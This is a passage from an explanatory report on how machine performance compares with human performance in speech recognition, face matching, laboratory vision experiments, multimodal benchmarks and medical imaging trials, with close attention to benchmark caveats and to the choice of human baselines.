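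Within a few years, machines also matched IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard, whose error rate was 5.1%. Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, reported 5.0% with a system that ran only one second behind the speaker. They put the human rate at about 5.5%, but measured against IBM's figure, their lead would again be about 20 words. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, also reached 5.0%, training on only 300 hours of calls, and wrote that they were "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". The same system's error rate on CallHome was still 10.0%, well above the 6.8% of IBM's best transcriber.

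### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

The Open ASR Leaderboard (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scores 86 speech recognition systems by the same rules on 12 datasets, which cover many kinds of recording. Systems have little room left to improve on easy recordings. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), all the commercial and open dictation systems tested had error rates between 0.8% and 2.5% on normal speech.

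When people whispered, though, four of these systems left out 26% to 32% of the words, while several others got worse by less than one point. For at least one of the four, the testers' own audio set-up caused the problem, rather than the model. A network trained for whispering can transcribe it accurately. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports errors on 1.31% of characters in whispered Mandarin and 0.63% in normal speech. A product can therefore fail badly in a condition that the underlying technology can handle, and a benchmark of normal speech would not reveal the failure.

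Comparisons between speech recognition systems and people in noise give mixed results. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) compared listeners with two systems on 40 Arabic sentences played over the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners repeated what they heard and could replay each sentence as often as they liked. The systems were Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and TurboScribe, a commercial service. At a signal-to-noise ratio of +10 decibels, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 decibels it has a tenth.

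| Accuracy (100% minus word error rate) | +10 decibels | −10 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 blind listeners | 98% | 85% |
| 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing | 95% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 55% |
| TurboScribe | 92% | 50% |
| 10 hearing-impaired listeners, without hearing aids | 80% | 25% |

Whether the machines reached "human level" depends on which listeners they are compared with. They were far behind the blind listeners, far ahead of the hearing-impaired ones, and not measurably different from the sighted students. The exact values deserve caution because, for the loudest noise, Aldholmi reports Whisper error rates of 25% on commands and 20% on questions, which cannot average out to the reported overall rate of 45%.

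Arabic is also harder for Whisper than English, which makes up much more of its training data. Aldholmi describes two English studies with better results for the machine. In one, Whisper did better than native listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in the noise of a real pub. In the other, which compared people with four systems on second-language English, only Whisper matched or beat the people, and only in mild noise. Accents affect accuracy even without noise. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that Whisper handles accented speech well, but that its accuracy varies with the speaker's first language.

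Word error rate may be the wrong measure for conversation. *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025) compared transcripts by people and by a network, both with access to visual information as well as sound. The network had the lower word error rate, but the human transcripts were closer in meaning to what the speaker had said. People got more of the content words right, such as nouns and verbs, but missed more of the small grammatical words. Microsoft's professional transcribers had also mostly dropped words like "I" and "and". Listeners in a conversation attend to what they need in order to reply, and word error rate counts the other words they miss as errors.

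People and machines can disagree about which speech is clear. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) compared four methods of disguising a speaker's voice. The method with the lowest machine error rate, 4.31%, was also the least intelligible to people, at 70.4%. The people judged single speech sounds while the machine transcribed whole sentences, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the strong correlation that Stolcke and Droppo found on natural telephone calls evidently does not carry over to altered voices.

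Human scores also depend on how well the listener knows the speaker. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight strangers who tried to transcribe 25 recordings had a character error rate of 118%, meaning they made more errors than there were characters. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant reached 42%, significantly better than a speech recognition system built for this speaker.

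### Matching faces

The usual face-matching task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In 2014 a team at Facebook tested its network DeepFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs of public figures. DeepFace got 97.35% of the pairs right, and people had earlier scored about 97.5%. The paper's title claimed only "closing the gap to human-level performance", which was accurate. But the human score came from untrained online workers, who hardly needed to compare the faces when they recognised a celebrity in both pictures. Both scores were also close to 100%, which left little room for improvement.

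In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave specialists a harder test. It had 20 pairs of photographs of strangers, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. Participants rated each pair from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). Forensic examiners, whose findings can serve as evidence in court, had three months and could use their usual tools. Students did the test in one sitting.

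The score is the area under the curve, or AUC. Across all combinations of one same-person pair and one different-person pair, it is the share in which the same-person pair got the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| People | Median AUC | Network with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| 31 students | 0.68 | 2015 network, 0.68 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 network, 0.76 |
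| 13 "superrecognisers", untrained people with a talent for faces | 0.83 | first 2017 network, 0.85 |
| 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker checks for the police | 0.87 | first 2017 network, 0.85 |
| 57 forensic facial examiners | 0.93 | second 2017 network, 0.96 |

In about two years, networks went from the level of a typical student to that of a typical professional. The last step, to the professional level, is the least certain because 12 and 8 pairs give only 96 combinations, and the gap between 0.93 and 0.96 is about three of them. Individuals also varied widely. About 35% of the examiners did better than the best network, and every group except the students had at least one person who made no errors, but each group of specialists also included someone who scored below the students' median.

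The choice of pairs probably favoured the networks. Phillips and colleagues selected pairs that had been too hard for students, examiners working under a time limit, and algorithms from 2006. They did not use deep networks in the selection, so the pairs were chosen partly because people get them wrong, but not because deep networks do.

The most useful result came from combining people with machines. The researchers converted the network's similarity score to the same seven-point scale and averaged it with the person's rating. If an examiner gives a pair +1 and the network gives it −2, the combined rating is −0.5. An examiner with the best network had a median AUC of 1.0, which was better than two examiners together. Without a machine, reaching 1.0 took four examiners or three superrecognisers. Averaging an examiner's ratings with the 2015 network's did not help. Averaging works best when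 the partners make different mistakes, so the result suggests that networks and examiners rely on partly different information. The test had only 20 pairs, so a perfect score doesn't mean that such teams never err.

Involving a person does not always produce this gain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that a person who only confirms a system's matches may be unable to correct its mistakes, because the system is often more accurate than the person and errs on the hard cases. In the 2018 study, by contrast, the examiners gave their ratings without seeing the network's.

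### NIST's evaluations

NIST continually tests face recognition software that developers submit. In some tests the software compares two photographs, as a passport gate does, and in others it searches a database for one person. In 2023, software from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces in a test with police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had again achieved top results in NIST's search test, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

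These numbers are weak evidence of parity with people, because the tests have no human baseline and nobody can search 12 million photographs by eye. The error rates also depend on image quality. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that the low rates come from mostly excellent mugshots, taken with an attendant present. They can't be assumed to hold for frames from a street camera.

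Face recognition accuracy also differs between demographic groups. In a 2019 study of nearly 200 algorithms, NIST found that the rate of false matches, in which software matches photos of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches, in which it fails to match two photos of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than 3. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results to March 2025, now lists these differences for each algorithm by age, sex and region of birth.

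The two errors have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, for example on poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person, so better photography can reduce them. False match rates differ between groups even in high-quality photographs, partly because some groups were under-represented in the training photographs.

To compare groups, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. For a group with ten times the average rate, the same threshold would produce about 30 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. An excellent overall score can therefore hide a serious problem for the people in that group.

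### Parity with whom

In both fields, the human score depended heavily on which people took the test. On CallHome, the human error rate was 11.3% or 6.8%, depending on who transcribed the calls and how carefully, while the best systems described here lowered theirs from 11.0% in 2016 to 10.0% in 2021. On the 20 face pairs, median scores for different groups of people ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, so networks reached human level in either 2015 or 2017, depending on the group. A claim of parity holds only for one dataset, one recording condition and one chosen group of people. Unless a forecast of when machines will match people at a task specifies all three in advance, almost any date within several years could count as correct.

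## Laboratory experiments on how people and machines see

Two systems can get the same score for different reasons. If every sheep in a benchmark stands on grass, a program that looks for grass does as well on sheep as a person who knows what a sheep looks like. The difference would show only in an unusual picture, such as one of a sheep in a kitchen. Vision researchers look for such differences by altering images, showing the same ones to people and neural networks, and comparing how often each is right and which images each gets wrong.

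Much of this work comes from Robert Geirhos, Felix Wichmann and their colleagues at the University of Tübingen. In their usual design, a person sees a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and then picks one of 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car or knife. A standard network processes the picture in a single pass from its first layer to its last, and the short exposure gives people little time to do more. The researchers convert the network's 1,000 ImageNet outputs into the same 16 categories, so the comparison doesn't test finer distinctions such as dog breeds.

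### Shape and texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested how people and neural networks classify images in which an object's shape and texture conflict. They used a program that repaints one picture with the surface of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call the result a cat, but ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

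Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 96% of the time, AlexNet's 43%, GoogLeNet's 31% and ResNet-50's 22%. Across the study's nine experiments, 97 people gave 48,560 answers, so chance cannot explain a gap this wide.

The cause was largely the training pictures. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. This network chose the shape 81% of the time and was also more accurate under many distortions absent from its training. The design could learn shapes, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage this, because texture was enough to do well on the benchmark. Reliance on texture may also be why GoogLeNet missed objects shown as sketches or plush toys in the 2014 contest.

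Later networks came closer to people's preference for shape without being trained on repainted pictures. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) at Google report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their network chose the shape 87% of the time. The preference for texture was therefore specific to certain networks and their training data rather than a permanent limit of deep learning.

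### Noise and blur

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on pictures with twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and low contrast, and collected about 83,000 human answers. Networks did about as well as people on clean pictures, but their accuracy usually fell much faster than people's as the distortion increased.

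One obvious remedy is to train networks on distorted pictures, but this worked only for the distortion used in training. A network trained on pictures with uniform noise, which makes every pixel a little lighter or darker at random, beat people on such pictures. Another network, trained on "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

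By 2021 networks had improved. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested people and networks on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred pictures and several kinds of noise. The human data consisted of 85,120 answers from 90 people. Some of the networks had trained on the usual million or so ImageNet photographs, others on up to about a billion pictures. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, and larger training sets accounted for much of the improvement.

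The people in this comparison saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and would do better on at least some of the sets with more time. The large training sets of a billion web pictures include many sketches and bad or blurred photographs, so the networks had probably been trained on some of the kinds of image in the test. That training makes the networks more useful, since real cameras produce bad photographs too. But it also makes the results weaker evidence that networks would perform well on a kind of image missing from their training data, which is what the 2018 experiment tested.

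### Error consistency

Accuracy alone cannot show whether two systems find the same pictures difficult. Counting how often they agree does not settle it either, because two systems that are both right 95% of the time will agree on most pictures even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore propose a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*. It compares the agreement between two systems with what their accuracies alone would produce:

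κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, a person and a network agree on a picture when both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they are actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, the observed agreement is 80%, and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 would mean that they shared no more errors than expected by chance.

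The same calculation works for Karpathy and GoogLeNet. Both were right on 1,352 of the 1,500 ImageNet photographs, and both were wrong on 30. Given their error rates, unrelated errors would have overlapped on only about 5 photographs, so they shared about six times as many errors as expected by chance (κ = 0.30). Bad labels probably account for some of the overlap, since a wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error for both.

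With altered images, the 2020 study found that people and networks had much less in common, with κ only slightly above zero. People agreed with each other well above chance, and so did networks, even those with quite different designs. The 2021 study found that training on much more data often moved networks' errors closer to those of people, but a large gap remained. Most networks, including those trained without labels, continued to resemble each other.

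If two networks tend to fail on the same images, using one to check the other catches few mistakes. A person may catch more, as in the face-matching study by Phillips and colleagues. A network can also be more accurate than people and still fail on images that nobody would expect to be difficult.

### Adversarial images

The panda that a network labelled a gibbon is an adversarial image, a picture altered to produce a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued against the view, held by many researchers, that such errors are malfunctions in which the network picks up meaningless noise.

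Researchers took small labelled pictures from ten categories and chose a new category at random for each. They added a faint pattern that made a network put the picture in the new category, then changed the label to match. A picture now labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to any person. They then trained a second network only on these pictures, most of which had labels that looked wrong. It classified 63% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

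The network could only have learned this from the faint patterns, so they must contain regularities that go with cats and dogs in new photographs, although people cannot see them. The same features can make a network generalise well and make it extremely sensitive to tiny changes. Its high score on new photographs is genuine, but may rest partly on features that a small alteration can reverse. The experiment does not show how often this causes errors in ordinary use, since an attacker has to search for the right pattern.

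### The dispute over fair comparison

Psychologists have long distinguished between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. A person who stumbles over a sentence may still know the grammar. Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that studies of networks often ignore this distinction. Human eyes see sharply only at the centre of the visual field and cannot register very small differences in brightness. If a network responds to a pattern too faint for the eye, people and the network may differ in what they can detect rather than in how they recognise objects.

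Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the limitations of machines, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had tried something like this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave their networks an input stage that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision, made adversarial images to fool those networks, and showed the images to people for less than a tenth of a second. The images pushed people toward wrong answers too.

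In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that looked like nonsense and asked them to guess which label a network had given each one. People chose the network's label more often than chance. However, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) repeated the work with other images and answer options in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, and found that the agreement was weak and depended heavily on the options offered. The competence argument is sound in principle, but people can use it to excuse any failure unless someone removes the supposed limitation and checks whether the failure disappears.

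In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier comparison of people and neural networks. That study had found that people can recognise an object from a surprisingly small piece of a photograph, but that their recognition drops sharply if the piece shrinks slightly further. Networks had shown no such drop, but the researchers had used human answers to select the pieces. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable pieces, its recognition also dropped sharply.

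They also show the opposite mistake, in which researchers credit a network with a human ability because it succeeds at a task. One of their networks learned to tell images with a closed outline from images with only open lines, which people do by seeing the whole figure. A network restricted to small patches of the image also did the task fairly well, so a high score was possible without perceiving the whole figure.

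The broadest criticism came from Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. Many neuroscientists call deep networks the best models of human vision because they predict people's errors and brain signals better than any other models. Bowers and colleagues argue that these predictions can succeed merely because features are correlated in the data. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict brain activity that responds to shape. Only experiments that vary one feature at a time can separate the two. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, and Bowers and colleagues find that networks explain almost none of the results.

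The journal published the article with replies. Golan and colleagues (2023) objected that networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, so the failure of one network refutes only that network. DiCarlo and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a useful theory must predict a response to any image, as a network does, whereas many psychological theories exist only in words. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) wrote that networks change quickly and that their current limitations are often soon overcome.

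The fall in texture preference between 2018 and 2023 supports this last point, while the low error consistency supports Bowers and colleagues. Much of the dispute is about whether networks explain the brain, which a network doesn't need to do to read road signs well. But the difference between how networks and people see matters to a forecaster when someone treats a human-level score as evidence that a system will work wherever people can. That inference depends on a similarity that mostly did not appear in the experiments on altered images.

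### Multimodal models and tasks people find easy

The networks in these experiments only named objects. Multimodal models can answer questions about any picture, so researchers can give them tasks that a person can do in seconds without special knowledge.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a test of 17 tasks that take more than one glance to solve. They include counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph, following one rope through a tangle, and finding the pairs of outlines that differ. Each task has five images. A program first draws the exact lines and shapes, which fixes the right answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into something like a photograph.

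Three people took the whole test and scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, an average of 96.1%, at about half a minute per image. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 images, or 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people are a very small sample, but testing more would be very unlikely to close the 85-point gap. Their high scores also suggest that the image generator had not corrupted the answers. The models' scores differ by only a few images, so the differences between them mean little.

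Answers had to match exactly, so a count of 11 instead of 12 was marked wrong, but near misses do not explain the low scores. On three tasks in which a model had to list what it passed along a path, most answers went wrong within the first two steps, and no model finished any path in 18 runs. When comparing two panels, models missed most of the real differences, and in some runs they answered "none" almost every time. More computation helped little. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% to 10.6% when its cost per image increased nearly a hundredfold.

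Firestone's distinction also applies here. A person can look back at the picture as often as necessary, while the models received it once, as a fixed series of numbers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested agents, versions of the models that can write and run their own image-analysis programs. The agent built on Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6%, compared with 3.5% for the model without tools, so the lower score understates what the system can do with ordinary software. But the agents took 12 to 15 minutes per image and often failed to detect their programs' errors. In one maze, an agent's program treated a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the route through it. All three agents failed on every image in which the task was to count the closed loops in a tangle.

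ActiveVision's published results do not include GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model that has scored much better on other tests of this kind. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on a test of intuitive visual reasoning, the highest of 25 models, while people scored 93.1%.

For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 short questions about pictures. Three adults had to answer each question correctly and independently, normally within 60 seconds, before it entered the test. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 37.2%. On 25 questions about tracing lines, GPT-6 Astra solved 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28%. Counting remained the weakest ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model solved more.

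In some errors, a model gives the expected answer instead of the visible one. One explosion-shaped speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts.

HumanSightBench counts a question as solved if any one of three attempts is right, which inflates the score. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt at every question would score about 66%, so GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single attempt may be well below 65.6%. Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered reliably, which lowers the score, but they do not specify which models they used or how many questions they dropped. A model's error rate on the remaining questions is a poor guide to how often it fails on everyday pictures. There is also no overall human score for comparison, because questions were included only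 if the three adults succeeded on them. The 60-second limit looks doubtful in at least one published example, where the right answer is 106 rings of the same colour.

In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks and compared the results with the benchmarks' reported human scores, where available.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
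|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reading printed and written text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |

The model trails people most at recognising and counting things, which people do with little effort, and leads them most at mathematics, which most people find hard. Rasheed and colleagues preferred difficult benchmarks on which current systems still had room to improve, so the scores show where weaknesses remain, not how well the model handles a typical photograph. The recognition score therefore does not mean that progress since ImageNet has reversed. The human scores also come from separate studies with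 different participants, so gaps of one point or less are not meaningful.

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 on these counting benchmarks and 27.5% on the counting questions in HumanSightBench. Evidently, the choice of questions can affect the score more than the choice of model, and a model can be much better at some counting tasks than at others.

The scoring method can also hide errors. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe 1,038 detailed pictures and gave a description zero if it got any essential fact wrong. Each picture has about four such facts. A model that gets each fact right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would average 90% across facts but get all four right in only 66% of descriptions. Under this rule the best model scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o, a widely used model from 2024, scored 12.6%. The researchers discarded pictures when the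 models drafting the reference descriptions could not agree, so the test may leave out the hardest cases.

In *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), models did about as well as people at judging from a 20-second clip whether two people already knew each other or had just met. All the pairs were playing the same ice-breaker game, so the topic didn't reveal the answer. In half of the 96 clips, the pair already knew each other. Separate groups of people read a transcript (94 people), listened to the sound (94) or watched the video with sound (92), and each person judged 32 clips. The human crowd's answer for a clip was the majority vote.

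| | Average person | Human crowd | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

None of the differences between the crowd and the best model was statistically significant, but with only 96 clips, the real difference could still be several points either way. Picking the best of several models after seeing the scores also favours the machines, and only 3 of the 26 models did reliably better than guessing. The task is hard for people too, and the average person who watched the video was wrong on almost four clips in ten. FriendBench is good evidence that a model can equal people at a difficult social judgement, but it does not contradict the failures at counting and tracing.

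With video, the best model, one of Google's Gemini models, again matched the crowd in overall accuracy but made different kinds of error. It recognised 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, while the crowd recognised 75% and 70%. The model answered "stranger" far more often, whereas the crowd had no clear preference. A product that used this model to find pairs who know each other would miss more than half of them. Still, unlike in the experiments with altered images, the errors of people and machines had a good deal in common, as both tended to do badly on the same clips. Within each kind of pair, the correlation between the crowd's accuracy on a clip and the models' was between 0.44 and 0.61.

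## Medical imaging in trials and daily practice

Researchers have studied the path of neural networks from benchmarks to daily use further in medicine than in any other field. Over about ten years they have tested networks on stored images, observed nurses and radiologists working with them, and run a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. Most of the evidence described here concerns breast cancer and diabetic eye disease.

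### Stored images

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer people with at least moderate damage to a specialist. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) describe a network that Google trained to detect this level of damage, using 128,175 photographs graded by ophthalmologists, in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The team started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which improved the results.

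Medical tests need two scores, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different costs:

sensitivity = diseased cases flagged / all diseased cases

specificity = healthy cases cleared / all healthy cases

The network gives each photograph a number between 0 and 1 and recommends a referral if the number is above a threshold its makers choose. In the larger of two tests, 683 of 8,788 clear photographs warranted a referral. At a low threshold, meant for screening, the network found 666 of the 683 (a sensitivity of 97.5%) and wrongly flagged about 535 of the other 8,105 (a specificity of 93.4%).

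| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.5% | 93.4% | 666 | 17 | about 535 |
| High | 90.3% | 98.1% | 617 | 66 | 150 |

At the low threshold, just over half of the photographs the network flagged warranted a referral. That share depends on how common the disease is. If only one photograph in 100 showed it, about 13% of the network's flags at the same threshold would be correct.

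The network did about as well as the individual ophthalmologists who graded the test photographs. But the correct answer was the majority decision of the eight graders, who were unanimous on only about a fifth of the photographs that called for a referral. The test also left out 1,158 photographs, 12% of the total, because they were not clear enough to grade in full. When Gulshan and colleagues counted these as needing a referral, the specificity at the low threshold fell to 84.0%.

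Breast screening allows a firmer check, since a biopsy can confirm a cancer and a later diagnosis can reveal one that the radiologists missed. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) tested another Google network on stored mammograms (X-rays of the breast) from about 26,000 British and 3,000 American women. The network's rate of missed cancers was 2.7 percentage points lower than that of the radiologists' original decisions in Britain and 9.4 points lower in the United States. Its false-alarm rate was 1.2 and 5.7 points lower, respectively. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the network's lead was over the first reader, not over the pair's joint decision.

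*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reported a much larger British test in 2026. On 115,973 mammograms, a later version of Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% compared with 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers found long after the screening.

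However, stored images cannot always show whether the network was right. If it flags a woman whom the radiologists sent home, nobody did a biopsy at the time, so she may have had an undiagnosed cancer or the alarm may have been false.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images away for grading, which could take ten weeks, while Google's network could in principle give a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that used the network.

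The main problem was unclear photographs, which the 2016 test had set aside. Google had designed the system to reject them, and nurses who screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, took many. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours. In good conditions, though, the system sped up the work, and Beede called one nurse, who screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable" with it.

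The network's accuracy held up in real clinics, at least for patients whose eyes the nurses could photograph. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. For sight-threatening disease, the network's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images, and the specificities were almost equal. The study had no comparison group screened without the network, so it could not show whether the network helped more people keep their sight.

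### The Swedish randomised trial

Experience with older software gave doctors a reason to ask for more than accuracy. From the late 1990s, American clinics bought programs that used hand-designed rules and features to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without such programs. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

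A tool can also mislead the person using it, and testing the network alone cannot measure this effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%.

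MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden, tested radiologists and a network working together. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a commercial network gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

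*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The full results, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), showed a clear difference. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, then added the cancers that had appeared since screening.

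| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. But finding more cancers is not always good, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Diagnosing those is called overdiagnosis. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. If the network helps to find dangerous cancers early, fewer should appear between screenings.

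The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. They narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI was better. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, or one fewer interval cancer for roughly every 4,800 women screened.

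The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because the formula for sensitivity counts an overdiagnosed tumour as a success. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the sensitivities are 338/420 and 262/355. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Chance may account for some of the other 65. The rest were presumably cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, or that would never have caused trouble.

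*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. These features are encouraging, but many overdiagnosed tumours share them. The trial did not measure deaths, but results from the next screening round would help to show whether the extra detections were a real benefit or overdiagnosis.

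Studies of stored images had suggested larger gains. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a network on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers, and estimated that it might have helped prevent about a fifth of them. In the 2026 British test, Google's system flagged 25% of interval cancers. The Swedish result is compatible with both figures and with no effect. A mark on a mammogram prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist acts on it and further tests confirm the cancer. The Swedish trial included those steps, while researchers working from stored images had to assume them.

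### Daily use in Germany

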